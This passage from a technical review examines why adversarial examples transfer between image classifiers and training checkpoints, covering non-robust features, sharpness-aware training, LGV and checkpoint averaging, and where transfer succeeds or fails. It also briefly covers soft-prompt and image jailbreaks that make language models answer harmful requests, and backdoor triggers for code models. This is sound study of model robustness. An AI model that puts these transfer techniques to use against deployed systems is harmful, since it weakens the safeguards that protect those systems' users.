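| Convolutional | 15.2 | 2.2 | 80% | 63% |

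The paper's abstract reports a shared space of about 25 dimensions, but that figure holds only for the pair of fully connected networks. The convolutional networks shared fewer than a tenth as many dimensions.

Even two shared directions are more than we would expect by chance. Two unrelated directions in a space of 784 pixels typically have a cosine of about 0.04, so to first order an attack on one model would have only about 4% of its full effect on the other.

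The transfer rate also depended on the attack. One method searched only the region around the image where the network is exactly linear. It could find smaller perturbations than the gradient method, but only 17% of them transferred, compared with 95% for the gradient method.

### Agreement from run to run

Two runs of the same training procedure end up with very different parameters, so comparing their decision boundaries shows how much of the boundary the procedure determines. Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues plotted the decision regions of many trained networks in *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?* (2022). Runs with the same architecture had very similar regions, while changing the architecture visibly changed the boundaries.

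The similarity also depended on width, the number of units or channels in each layer. Somepalli and colleagues report that very narrow and very wide networks reproduced their boundaries well, which implies that networks of some widths in between did so less reliably. Parameter distance would suggest that wide networks reproduce their boundaries less reliably, because they have more parameters in which two runs can differ.

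Lei, He and colleagues (2022) measured this agreement in *Understanding Deep Learning via Decision Boundary*. Their "decision boundary variability" is the probability that two training runs give the same image different labels. They trained each of their networks ten times and compared the runs on 100,000 synthetic images that resembled CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. Disagreement fell as training went on and as the training set grew. It rose when some training labels were wrong and when they used adversarial training.

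In nearly all their experiments, disagreement closely followed the test error. They also prove that the error rate $e$ and the disagreement $v$ satisfy

$$e\ge 1-\sqrt{1-v}$$

Two runs that each have a 5% error rate give different labels to at most 9.75% of images. Any accurate training procedure will therefore produce runs that mostly agree on ordinary images, even if their decision boundaries differ elsewhere.

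A measure like this counts only the images between the two boundaries, as Banerjee, Marrinan and colleagues (2024) illustrate in *Measuring training variability from stochastic optimization using robust nonparametric testing*. So, like function distance, it can miss differences that matter only for attacked images. It can also miss differences on ordinary images. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) reports that when separate runs all predict the correct label, their probabilities for it can vary significantly.

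Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall (2020), in *Let's Agree to Agree*, tested whether separately trained networks agree on images outside their training data, but they didn't test adversarial examples. They trained 27 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet from different random starts and found that the networks gave almost all test images the same labels, even when the labels were wrong. Agreement was lower on photographs from another dataset, lower again on computer-generated images and lowest on random pixels, but always above chance.

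They also looked at when each network learned each image. Separate runs learned the same images at about the same time, and networks trained on different parts of a training set learned the test images in almost the same order. Stronger architectures first learned the images that weaker ones could learn, then learned others. A classifier that wasn't a neural network learned in a different order, and on some artificial datasets even networks with the same architecture learned in different orders from one another. The shared order therefore seems to depend on both the structure of natural images and the way neural networks learn it.

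### Predictive but fragile patterns in the data

If two models learn from the same kind of images, they may come to rely on the same patterns. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that many of these patterns are good predictors of the class that a small perturbation can reverse. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number. With two classes, labelled $y=1$ and $y=-1$, a feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

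$$\mathbb E[y\,f(x)]\ge\rho>0$$

It is robust if it stays useful when an attacker chooses the worst allowed perturbation for each image:

$$\mathbb E\Big[\min_{\delta}\,y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma>0$$

A non-robust feature helps a model predict the label, but a small change to the input can make it misleading. Suppose that in pictures of cats, each of the 3,072 pixel values is on average 0.01 higher or lower than normal, following a fixed pattern, and that in pictures of dogs the pattern is reversed. If each value also varies independently by about 0.1 from picture to picture, nobody could see the pattern. But suppose a model adds up the differences from normal, reversing the sign wherever the pattern lowers the value for cats. The total is about 31 for cats and −31 for dogs, with a random variation of only 5.5, so it identifies the animal almost perfectly. An attacker who can change each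 pixel value by up to 0.031 can move the total for a cat from 31 to about −65.

Any network trained on these pictures, whatever its parameters or architecture, could learn the pattern. The attack reverses the pattern in the picture, so it would mislead every model that relies on that pattern.

To test whether real images contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues trained a network on images with apparently wrong labels:

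1. Train an ordinary network on correctly labelled images.
2. Choose a new class for each training image, either at random or by a fixed rule, such as "every dog becomes a cat".
3. Perturb the image slightly so that the network assigns it to the new class.
4. Label the perturbed image with the new class.
5. Train a second network from scratch on these images only, and test it on ordinary images with correct labels.

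The second network classified ordinary images well, although every label in its training data looked wrong to a person. It must have learned to do this from the perturbations, not from what people see in the images. With random classes, the visible animal gave almost no information about the label. A network that relied on the visible animal under the fixed rule would have classified ordinary dogs as cats.

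A new network learned to recognise real cats from perturbations computed with the first network's gradients, so those perturbations could not have exploited only peculiarities of the first network's parameters. Ilyas and colleagues suggest that two models are likely to learn similar non-robust features, so a perturbation that changes these features will fool both.

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" describes a training set that mostly contained the features an adversarially trained network relies on. Ordinary training on these images produced a network with some resistance to attacks, even if its architecture differed from that of the network used to build the set. Vulnerability therefore depends on the data as well as the training method.

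### Objections to the feature account

The experiment shows that adversarial perturbations can contain useful features, but not that all of them do. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge this and mention Preetum Nakkiran, who constructed adversarial examples from which a network can't learn to classify ordinary images.

*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such examples "adversarial bugs" and describes them as blind spots of one set of weights. If so, parameter closeness could affect whether bugs transfer, even if it doesn't affect the transfer of examples that rely on shared features. A bug might still work on the next checkpoint, which has nearly the same weights, but there would be no particular reason to expect it to work on a separately trained network.

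One could test this by making adversarial examples on one network, sorting them by whether they fool a separately trained one, and training a new network on each group with the apparently wrong labels. The examples that transferred should teach a new network to classify ordinary images, and the others should teach it much less. Trying both groups on the first network's next checkpoint would show whether the examples that didn't transfer still fool it after a small change in its parameters.

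Other papers question what these non-robust features are. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that if they were as useful as natural image features, a network should be able to learn good representations from them alone. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many of them respond to small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, rather than to meaningless patterns in the dataset. Either view is compatible with the explanation of transfer, which only requires the two models to rely on the same features.

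### Attacks that need no source model

Tramèr and colleagues had already shown the influence of the data more directly, by attacking several models without using a source model. For a task with two classes, handwritten 3s and 7s, they computed the average image of each class. They then moved every image a distance of 4 in the direction from its own class average to the other.

| Model | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy on shifted images |
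|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98.2% | 39% |
| Quadratic | 99.3% | 51% |
| Fully connected network | 99.3% | 43% |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 76% |

Similarity between source and target models can't explain these results, because the attack didn't use a source model. All four models had learned to rely on the difference between the class averages, though the convolutional network relied on it least, or less directly than the others. Tramèr and colleagues proved that the attack must work on any accurate quadratic model for this task, but the conditions of their proof didn't hold for the convolutional network.

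The same attack worked on malware detectors. Changing an average of fewer than 10 of a program's 1,000 features lowered a linear model's accuracy to 65% and a neural network's to 72%.

Training two models on the same data doesn't guarantee that adversarial examples transfer between them, as Tramèr and colleagues showed with images of 3s and 7s. On the original images, more than 60% of adversarial examples transferred between a linear and a quadratic model. The researchers then altered two pixels in the centre of each image so that they had opposite signs in 3s and the same sign in 7s. The product of the two pixels now identified the digit perfectly. A quadratic model can use this product, but a linear model can't, because it can only add up weighted pixel values.

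Both models trained on these images were easy to fool, but neither model's adversarial examples fooled the other. An attack on the linear model changed the strokes of the digit, and an attack on the quadratic model changed the sign of the product of two pixels. The paper describes the second attack as flipping the sign of both pixels, but that would leave the product unchanged, so it presumably flipped only one. An attacker had to combine the two perturbations to fool both models.

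This example is artificial, and Tramèr and colleagues leave open whether any real dataset behaves like it. But it shows that to share adversarial examples, models also have to learn the same features from the data, and that their architecture can prevent this.

### Similar architectures

Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, compared source and target models from several families of image classifiers. They made adversarial examples from 2,000 ImageNet photographs using four small networks and tested them on eight large ones. Their attack limits the perturbation to 16/255, uses momentum, and combines gradients from darker copies of the image.

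The table gives the accuracy of three ordinarily trained targets. Lower accuracy means that more of the attacks transferred.

| Target | No attack | Source from the same family | Best source from another family |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-201 | 74.8% | 8.5% | 15.1% |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 76.2% | 14.4% | 26.0% |
| ViT-Base | 83.8% | 33.9% | 43.9% |

All the sources in the table also had ordinary training, and the best one for each target was the smaller network from the target's own family. This agrees with Mamede and colleagues' results for deepfake detectors.

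How well adversarial examples transfer between models seems to depend more on the design of the layers than on the family name. Adversarial examples from the ordinary EfficientNet-B0 reduced the accuracy of MobileNetV3 to 5.4%, while those from MobileNetV2 only reduced it to 21.3%. Awad and colleagues point out that MobileNetV3 borrows parts of its design from EfficientNet.

Attacks also transferred between convolutional networks and vision transformers, which process images in very different ways, so similar architecture can't be the whole explanation. Architecture probably affects which of the many predictive patterns in the data a network learns first or relies on most.

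### Robust training

Awad and colleagues also made and tested adversarial examples on adversarially trained versions of the same networks. The table gives the average accuracy of the eight targets.

| Source | Ordinary targets | Adversarially trained targets |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 78.3% | 64.3% |
| Ordinary | 32.9% | 48.1% |
| Adversarially trained | 26.6% | 13.2% |

Adversarially trained (robust) sources produced more effective attacks on both kinds of target, lowering the accuracy of each by 51 or 52 points. Ordinary sources lowered the accuracy of ordinary targets by 45 points and that of robust targets by only 16. Awad and colleagues emphasise the 13.2% in the last cell and conclude that robust networks are especially vulnerable to one another, but the robust targets were already less accurate without any attack.

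Robust sources also lost their advantage over ordinary ones within model families. Against an ordinary DenseNet-201, EfficientNet-B7 or ViT-Base, the ordinary version of a smaller model from the same family was a better source than its robust version. If the attacker doesn't know the target's architecture, a robust source is the safer choice. Against the ordinary ViT-Base, a robust EfficientNet-B0 was a better source than even an ordinary ViT-Tiny, which is from the target's own family, reducing accuracy to 29.7% instead of 33.9%.

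These results could fit the feature account if transfer also depends on robust features. To fool a robust network, an attacker has to change features that are hard to change, and nearly all accurate models probably rely on these. An attack on an ordinary network can instead change fragile features that only some targets use and that robust targets mostly ignore, which would explain why attacks from ordinary sources did so badly on robust targets. If transfer depended only on non-robust features, robust sources should have been worse, because adversarial training discourages a network from using those features.

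Awad and colleagues support this explanation with pictures showing which pixels influenced a network's prediction. For a photograph of an ostrich, the robust DenseNet-121 relied on the head, body and legs, while the ordinary version relied more on feather texture and background. A few such pictures don't show that this difference caused the better transfer. Robust networks may also be better sources because, like the strongly regularised models that Demontis and colleagues tested, they have a smoother loss with fewer peculiarities for attacks to exploit.

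The size of the attack probably matters too. Awad and colleagues trained their robust networks with a budget of 2/255 and attacked them with a budget eight times as large, so the attack could easily change features that the networks had learned to protect against small perturbations. With a smaller attack budget, adversarial examples made on robust networks might transfer less well. The ordinary networks also used published weights, so they may have differed from the robust ones in other training settings.

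Adversarial training also shows that agreement on ordinary images is a poor guide to transfer. It made separate runs disagree more on ordinary images in the CIFAR experiments by Lei and colleagues, but adversarially trained networks shared more adversarial examples in the ImageNet experiments. The datasets and architectures differ, but the two results are compatible because only the second concerns attacked images.

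### Attacks on inputs and on representations

The attacks so far all change the model's input. An attacker with access to a model's internals can instead change its representation of the input, which is the list of numbers that one layer passes to the next. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) shows that even two models that compute exactly the same function needn't share these attacks.

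Suppose a network turns an input $x$ into a representation $\phi(x)$ and computes the margin $w\cdot\phi(x)$. A second network uses the representation $Q^{-1}\phi(x)$ and the weights $Q^\top w$, where $Q$ is any invertible matrix. It computes

$$(Q^\top w)\cdot\big(Q^{-1}\phi(x)\big)=w\cdot\phi(x)$$

The two networks give the same margin for every input, so every attack on the input works equally well on both. But if the attacker adds $\delta$ to the representation, the first network's margin changes by $w\cdot\delta$ and the second's by $w\cdot Q\delta$.

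For example, suppose that the first network has weights $w=(2,1)$ and represents an image as $(3,1)$, which gives a margin of 7. Rotating both vectors clockwise by a right angle gives the second network's weights, $(1,-2)$, and its representation of the same image, $(1,-3)$, and the margin is still 7.

| Attack | Margin of the first network | Margin of the second network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 7 |
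| Change the image so that the first network represents it as $(-1,-1)$ | −3 | −3 |
| Add $(-4,-2)$ to the representation | −3 | 7 |

The attack on the representation fools the first network and has no effect on the second. Reordering the hidden units is a special case of $Q$. An attack that adds a large number to whichever unit comes first will usually have a different effect after the reordering puts another unit there. The reordering doesn't change the effect of attacks on the input.

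If $Q$ is a random rotation, the strongest attack on the first network is as likely to raise the second network's margin as to lower it. The ratio of the change in the second network's margin to the change in the first's is the cosine of the angle between $w$ and $Qw$. Its average absolute value is about $\sqrt{2/(\pi H)}$ for a representation with $H$ numbers. With 512 numbers, the second margin changes on average by about 3.5% as much as the first, and the chance that it changes by at least 20% as much is below one in 10,000.

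Gupta and colleagues trained ten ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 from different random starts, then looked for a single perturbation that would make a network classify 20 images of one class as another. Perturbations of the images worked almost as well on the other networks as on the one used to find them. Perturbations of a hidden layer mostly failed to transfer, although those of the earliest layer attacked sometimes did. If the study's limits on perturbation size refer to the usual brightness scale, even the smallest, 0.25, is eight times the standard limit for CIFAR-10. The image perturbations might have transferred less well under ordinary limits.

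They found the same difference in language models. To attack a representation, they optimised 80 vectors and inserted them where word vectors would normally go. These soft prompts could make the attacked model answer harmful requests, but they almost never worked on independently developed models. Attacks made of ordinary text transferred much better. Text they optimised on two vision-language models at a time also worked on some of the 14 others, with success rates from 0 to 100%.

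The proof does less to explain why image jailbreaks failed to transfer between vision-language models in Schaeffer and colleagues' earlier experiments. Gupta and colleagues suggest that an image acts like an attack on the representation, because the connecting network turns it into vectors for the language model. But the image is still an input to the whole system. If two systems responded identically to every image, every image jailbreak would transfer between them, however different their internal representations were. The failures therefore mean the systems respond differently to these images. Differences between the connecting networks may well be the reason, but the proof can't show this because its example uses two identical functions.

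The proof also assumes that two networks differ only by a matrix, and Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real networks differ in more complicated ways. The proof is mainly useful for showing the limits of what a shared decision boundary can explain. If two networks share a boundary in input space, attacks on the input transfer between them, but attacks on a hidden layer transfer only if the layers also represent things in the same coordinates.

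Related checkpoints can meet this stricter condition. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on three datasets and saved it every 200 steps, up to 800, which gave them 13 checkpoints including the original model. Soft prompts transferred consistently between these checkpoints, both within one fine-tuning run and between runs on different datasets, often without losing any of their effect. They didn't report the parameter distances, so we can't tell whether the prompts transferred because the parameters were close or because the checkpoints shared a starting point. Either would tend to keep each hidden unit in the same position in the network.

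The checkpoints' representations of the same text had an average cosine similarity above 0.9 between the fine-tuned models and below 0.05 between independently developed ones. Centred kernel alignment was above 0.99 between the fine-tuned models, but also for some of the independent pairs. It is a poor predictor of whether attacks on representations transfer because it ignores rotations. If the two networks in the example differed only by a rotation, their score would be perfect, although the attack on one network's representation has no effect on the other.

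## Which checkpoints produce examples that fool other models

Adversarial examples made with one checkpoint usually fool other checkpoints from the same training run, but some checkpoints produce examples that work much better against separately trained models. The most accurate checkpoint is often not the best source of these examples.

Gubri, Cordy and Le Traon (2023), in *Going Further*, trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 for 150 epochs and attacked it after every epoch. The learning rate started at 0.1, and they divided it by 10 at epochs 50 and 100. They made adversarial examples in 50 steps, with perturbations of at most 4/255, then tested them on another ResNet-50 and on nine fully trained models with other architectures. They used only images that all ten targets classified correctly before the attack.

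For every target, transfer was highest between epochs 51 and 55, just after the first cut in the learning rate. It jumped again after the second cut but otherwise declined, even as the source became more accurate on ordinary images. Examples from epoch 54 fooled the targets 70.2% of the time on average, compared with 56.1% for examples from the finished network. Stopping early helped more against models unlike the source. It raised the rate from 81.2% to 87.8% on the other ResNet-50, and from 26.3% to 44.3% on VGG-19.

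On ImageNet, where the learning rate dropped at epochs 30 and 60, the best epoch for transfer to eight of the ten targets also came soon after a drop. Transfer to the other two, both vision transformers, levelled off at a low rate instead of falling. Stopping early raised the average transfer rate by only about two percentage points, from 17.8% to 20.0%.

Five more networks were trained on CIFAR-10 to check whether the peak in transfer depends on the learning rate or on the amount of training. Each had a single learning rate cut, at epoch 25, 50, 75, 100 or 125. The peak followed the cut each time, although it was smaller at epoch 25, when the network was still improving quickly. At a constant learning rate, transfer levelled off without a peak. Since only the schedule differed between these networks, this is good evidence that cutting the learning rate causes the peak.

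Gubri and colleagues picture the training loss as a valley. At a high learning rate, each step tends to overshoot the lowest point and land on the opposite slope. After the learning rate is cut, the steps are short enough to descend towards the valley floor. To test this, they estimated how far each step overshot and found more overshooting in the five epochs before each cut than in the epochs just after it.

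### Two measures of sharpness

Sharpness depends on how the training loss curves as the parameters change. Let $H$ be the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss with respect to the parameters. Near a minimum, moving the parameters a distance $r$ in the direction of a unit vector $v$ raises the loss by about

$$\tfrac12\,r^2\,v^\top Hv$$

Gubri and colleagues used two measures based on this matrix:

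- The largest eigenvalue of $H$ is the value of $v^\top Hv$ in the direction in which the loss curves most.
- The trace of $H$ is the sum of $v^\top Hv$ over a full set of perpendicular directions. Dividing it by the number of parameters gives the average curvature in a random direction.

These measures can differ greatly. *LGV* (Gubri, Cordy and colleagues, 2022) reported a largest eigenvalue of 558 and a trace of 16,258 for an ordinary ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, which has 25.6 million parameters. By the formula, moving the parameters a distance of 0.1 would raise the loss by about 2.8 in the sharpest direction and by about 0.000003 in a random direction.

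In the CIFAR-10 run, both measures of sharpness dropped abruptly after each cut in the learning rate, just as transfer peaked. Sharpness then rose slowly while transfer fell. Gubri and colleagues conclude that the network settles into deep, sharp minima of the loss, where what it has learned is too specific to transfer well.

But sharpness can't determine transfer by itself. Rescaling the earlier network $a\,\mathrm{relu}(wx)$ from $(a,w)=(1,1)$ to $(0.1,10)$ leaves its adversarial examples unchanged. If the loss is half the squared error on one training example, $x=1$ with a target of 1, this rescaling raises both measures of sharpness from 2 to about 100. If sharpness predicts transfer in practice, it must correlate with some change in the function itself, such as a change in its input gradients.

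### Do networks learn robust features first?

Earlier researchers had explained the benefit of early stopping by proposing that a network learns robust features, which transfer well, before fragile ones, which transfer less reliably.

Gubri and colleagues tested whether transfer declines later in training because models shift from robust to non-robust features. They trained one source model on each of two datasets from Ilyas and colleagues, one containing mostly robust features and the other mostly non-robust features, and attacked ordinary target models. If the shift explained the decline, transfer from the source trained on non-robust features should have kept improving as that model learned more of them. Instead, transfer from both sources peaked around epochs 50 and 100 and then declined.

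They also reversed the test by attacking an ordinary source model and trying the examples on four targets, one trained on robust features and three on non-robust ones. The same source epoch worked best against all four, whereas the older explanation predicts that later checkpoints would work better against the non-robust targets.

This makes a simple trade between robust and non-robust features an unlikely cause of the peak. The experiments measured transfer, not features directly, so they don't show the order in which networks learn these features. The training sets also don't perfectly separate the two kinds of feature.

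### Training for a flat minimum

If sharpness or something linked to it harms transfer, training that avoids sharp minima should produce better sources. Sharpness-aware minimisation, or SAM, does this by calculating each training step at a nearby point where the loss is higher. Leaving out weight decay, one step is

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\,\nabla_\theta L(\theta_t+e_t),\qquad e_t=\rho\,\frac{\nabla_\theta L(\theta_t)}{\lVert\nabla_\theta L(\theta_t)\rVert}$$

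The radius $\rho$ sets how far away that point is. Suppose a sharp minimum with curvature 100 and a flat one with curvature 1 both have zero loss. At a distance of 0.05, the loss is 0.125 around the sharp minimum and about 0.001 around the flat one. At 0.3, the losses are 4.5 and 0.045. A larger radius therefore makes SAM avoid sharp minima much more strongly.

Gubri and colleagues found that a radius much larger than the usual 0.05 gave the best transfer, though their paper gives it as 0.3 in one place and 0.4 in another. The table compares ResNet-50 sources by their average transfer rate to ten targets, with a perturbation budget of 4/255. Slight adversarial training uses very small perturbations.

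| How the source was trained | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Cost relative to ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training to the end | 56.1% | 17.8% | 1 |
| Ordinary training, stopped early | 70.2% | 20.0% | 0.4 and 0.8 |
| Average of weights late in training | 60.3% | 20.8% | 1 |
| Slight adversarial training | 62.5% | 49.7% | 8 and 4 |
| SAM with a large radius | 85.5% | 48.8% | 2 |

SAM beat early stopping by 15.3 points on CIFAR-10 and 28.8 points on ImageNet. Higher accuracy on unaltered images can't explain the gain, because the SAM network was slightly less accurate than the ordinary one on ImageNet (74.5% versus 75.7%).

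The gain doesn't come from regularisation in general either. Stronger weight decay didn't improve transfer, and a ResNet-50 source worked best with the same weight decay as the targets. Demontis and colleagues did find that strongly regularised models were better sources, but their models were much smaller.

SAM helped much less against transformers. On ImageNet, its examples fooled a separate ResNet-50 85.7% of the time but the transformer ViT-B only 4.0% of the time. Examples from slight adversarial training fooled ResNet-50 less often (76.3%) and ViT-B more often (17.4%). Adversarial training therefore seems to contribute something that flatness doesn't, and robust features are still a plausible explanation.

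A source model's robustness may be a poor guide to how well its adversarial examples transfer. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) ranked 68 defended CIFAR-10 models by accuracy under AutoAttack and picked one at random from each tenth of the ranking. The correlation between robustness and transfer was between −0.5 and 0.5, depending on the attack. Ten models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship.

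### Collecting checkpoints at a high learning rate

LGV (Large Geometric Vicinity) collects many checkpoints instead of looking for one good one. Gubri and colleagues trained a finished ResNet-50 for ten more epochs at a constant learning rate of 0.05, half the initial rate of its original training. They saved the weights four times per epoch, giving 40 checkpoints. Each attack step used the gradient of a different, randomly chosen checkpoint, so the attack needed no more gradient computations than an attack on a single model.

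In an earlier experiment, adding random noise to the source model's weights at each attack step improved transfer to all eight target models. Adding random noise directly to the input gradients didn't help at any strength tested. To first order, weight noise also changes the input gradient, but mainly in directions in which that gradient is sensitive to the weights. It may therefore blur details that depend on one exact set of weights, while noise added directly to the gradient only makes it less accurate.

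The table shows how often the examples fooled three of the targets.

| Source | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-201 | Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting network | 45.3% | 17.5% | 5.3% |
| Starting network with noise in its weights | 60.6% | 22.9% | 6.6% |
| One network with the average of LGV's weights | 84.9% | 44.2% | 12.2% |
| LGV's checkpoints in turn | 95.4% | 69.3% | 25.3% |

Gubri and colleagues explain the improvement by supposing that the target's loss, plotted over possible images, looks like a shifted copy of the source's. An attack that ends on a narrow peak of the source's loss may then miss the target's peak, but one that ends on a broad peak may still produce an image with a high loss on the target.

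For example, suppose the source's loss is 5 at the adversarial image and falls to $5-ct^2$ at a distance $t$ from it. Suppose also that the target's loss is the same curve shifted by 0.2. The adversarial image then has a loss of 4.8 on the target when $c=5$ and 1 when $c=100$. If the target misclassifies images whose loss is above 2, only the attack on the broader peak, where $c=5$, transfers.

This hypothesis concerns how flat the loss is as the image changes, while the Hessian measures how flat it is as the parameters change. In a fully connected network whose first layer computes $Wx+b$, changing the image $x$ by $\delta$ has exactly the same effect as adding $W\delta$ to the bias $b$. So if the loss changes little when the first-layer biases change slightly, it also changes little for some small changes to the image. But the training loss is an average over ordinary images, so a flat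 minimum in it doesn't guarantee a broad peak in the loss around an adversarial example.

Gubri and colleagues looked for the connection by plotting the loss over planes through 500 test images and their adversarial examples. LGV's loss was smoother than the starting network's, and the ResNet-50 target's loss looked like a shifted version of LGV's. This supports the hypothesis for similar models, although each plane shows only two of the many directions in which images can differ.

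### More evidence on flat peaks

Attackers can also search for broad peaks directly. An attack called RAP does this by finding images whose loss stays high even after the worst small change to the image. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, RAP examples made on ResNet-50 fooled VGG-16 87.8% of the time and ViT 23.8% of the time, about 30 and 9 percentage points more than the attack with momentum. Gubri and colleagues found that RAP worked even better on a source trained with SAM, so a flat source and a broad peak in image space seem to contribute separately to transfer.

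*Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of flatness around an adversarial image. Zeroth-order flatness means the loss changes little near the image, and first-order flatness means the gradient of the loss stays small there. Attacks that sought both kinds transferred better than attacks that sought only one.

*Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (2025) describes a flat maximum as one where small changes to the model's parameters barely change the loss. For neighbouring checkpoints, this is almost the same as transfer, because an adversarial image whose loss stays high as the parameters move slightly will also fool the nearby model. It explains much less about transfer between separately trained models, whose parameters are far apart.

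Researchers also use sharpness-aware sources for other kinds of attack. *Transferable Backdoor Attacks for Code Models via Sharpness-Aware Adversarial Perturbation* (2026) trains its source with SAM to find triggers that also work on other models of program code, but doesn't test why this works. Wang and colleagues found that some published transfer attacks didn't beat established baselines under common settings, so gains reported in a single paper warrant caution.

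### Why flatness isn't enough

LGV's checkpoints were flatter than the starting network, but each one was usually a worse source of transferable adversarial examples when used alone. The table gives three measures of sharpness. The last column shows the average rise in loss after moving the parameters a distance of 100 in random directions.

| Network | Largest eigenvalue | Trace | Rise in loss |
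|---|---|---|---|
| Starting network | 558 | 16,258 | 6.67 |
| Single LGV checkpoint | 168 | 4,295 | 1.12 |
| Average of LGV's weights | 30 | 1,837 | 0.40 |

The network with averaged weights is both the flattest and a good source, but its flatness may not be the reason. Let $\bar\theta$ be the average of the $K$ checkpoints' parameters. To first order, each checkpoint's input gradient differs from the gradient at $\bar\theta$ by an amount proportional to $\theta_k-\bar\theta$. These differences sum to zero, so

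$$\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\nabla_xL(\theta_k)\approx\nabla_xL(\bar\theta)$$

Attacking the averaged network is therefore roughly the same as attacking with the checkpoints' average gradient. Gubri and colleagues derive this themselves, and it means we can't use the averaged network to separate the effect of flatness from that of averaging.

They also argue that the directions in which LGV's checkpoints differ from their average are useful in themselves. When they added these differences from one run to the averaged weights of another, transfer was 8.6 points better than with random noise, though 7.5 points worse than with the second run's own checkpoints. The random noise had the same strength for every weight, whereas the borrowed differences could be larger in some layers than in others, so part of the 8.6 points could come from that variation in strength. A fairer comparison would match the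 strength of the noise to that of the differences in each layer.

### Averaging checkpoints from one run

Training a network already produces checkpoints, so an attacker may not need to train for extra epochs. In *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability with Checkpoints of a Single Model’s Training* (CVPR 2025), Li, He and colleagues selected checkpoints from a single 100-epoch run and averaged their input gradients at every attack step.

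They preferred checkpoints with a small accuracy gap (training accuracy minus validation accuracy). They discarded checkpoints with less than 60% of the final validation accuracy and gave each remaining one a weight proportional to $e^{-\text{gap}}$. They then kept the highest-weighted checkpoints that together made up 98% of the total weight. If the gap is in percentage points, a checkpoint with a gap of 2 gets about 20 times the weight of one with a gap of 5. On ImageNet, this left about 40 checkpoints.

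The table gives the average success rates on four convolutional and four transformer targets. The attacks took ten steps with a budget of 16/255.

| Source | Convolutional targets | Transformer targets |
|---|---|---|
| Four finished models with different architectures | 52.4% | 37.6% |
| LGV on ResNet-18 | 85.2% | 29.1% |
| Checkpoints of one ResNet-18 | 89.1% | 33.3% |
| Checkpoints of one ViT-Tiny | 40.7% | 45.9% |
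| Checkpoints of both | 91.1% | 61.8% |

Adversarial examples made with the checkpoints of one ResNet-18 fooled convolutional targets far more often than those made with the four finished models, but fooled transformers slightly less often. The comparison is uneven because it compares about 40 checkpoints with four models, only two of which are convolutional. Li and colleagues also tried using four randomly chosen checkpoints at each step. The success rates fell to 82.1% on convolutional targets and 26.8% on transformers, so the checkpoints kept most of their advantage on convolutional targets. But this attack could still use up to 40 different checkpoints over its ten steps.

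On CIFAR-10, attacks using 40 checkpoints of one ResNet-18 had a success rate of 99.9%, compared with 91.7% for four finished convolutional models. Using 40 finished models, ten of each architecture, gave 98.2%, so most of the checkpoints' lead over the four models came from their number. The remaining lead is small in percentage points, but the attack failed on only 0.1% of images instead of 1.8%. The perturbation budget was twice the usual one for CIFAR-10, which left little room for any method to do better. There was no equal-size comparison on ImageNet or with transformers.

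The checkpoints produced examples that fooled the targets even when the source and target models shared no training images. Li and colleagues trained the source on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images and the targets on the other 45,000, and the success rate was still 98.4%.

On ImageNet, examples from checkpoints chosen uniformly at random fooled convolutional targets 80.8% of the time, compared with 89.1% for checkpoints chosen by accuracy gap. Adding the 40 or so checkpoints with the largest gaps lowered the success rate. Li and colleagues conclude that later checkpoints rely more on details of the training images or architecture that other models don't share.

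### Alike and different at the same time

It may seem contradictory that checkpoints share adversarial examples and yet differ enough for averaging to help. But two gradients can have a large part in common and still differ in the rest. Suppose the input gradient of checkpoint $k$ is

$$g_k=c+r+u_k$$

where $c$ is common to models trained on the task, $r$ is peculiar to this training run and $u_k$ is peculiar to this checkpoint. Averaging $K$ checkpoints leaves $c$ and $r$ unchanged. If the $u_k$ are unrelated to one another, averaging divides their squared length by about $K$.

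Suppose that $c$, $r$ and $u_k$ are perpendicular and have squared lengths 1, 1 and 2. Two checkpoints of the same run then have a gradient alignment of 0.5, while a checkpoint and a separately trained model have an alignment of 0.25. The table shows how averaging affects alignment with an outside model.

| Source | Alignment with an outside model |
|---|---|
| One checkpoint | 0.25 |
| 40 checkpoints of one run | 0.35 |
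| Four separately trained models | 0.38 |
| 40 separately trained models | 0.48 |

Averaging helps even though the checkpoints are twice as well aligned with one another as with the outside model. In a real run, neighbouring checkpoints probably also share much of $u_k$, so checkpoints spread over a longer part of training should be more useful together. LGV's high learning rate may have the same effect because it moves the network further between saves. This would explain why its checkpoints work well together although each is a poor source alone.

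In this example, separately trained models do better than checkpoints because averaging them also removes what is peculiar to each run. In the CIFAR-10 comparison, the checkpoints did better. This calculation can give that result only if $r$ is small and the finished models have larger peculiar parts than the selected checkpoints. Another possible explanation is that some finished models were so confident that their cross-entropy gradients added little to the average.

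The transformer results are consistent with a larger $r$. All the checkpoints of a ResNet-18 share whatever is peculiar to convolutional networks, so averaging them can't remove it. Adding the checkpoints of a ViT-Tiny to the average can remove it, and this addition raised the success rate on transformers from 33.3% to 61.8%.

### Sharpness or overfitting?

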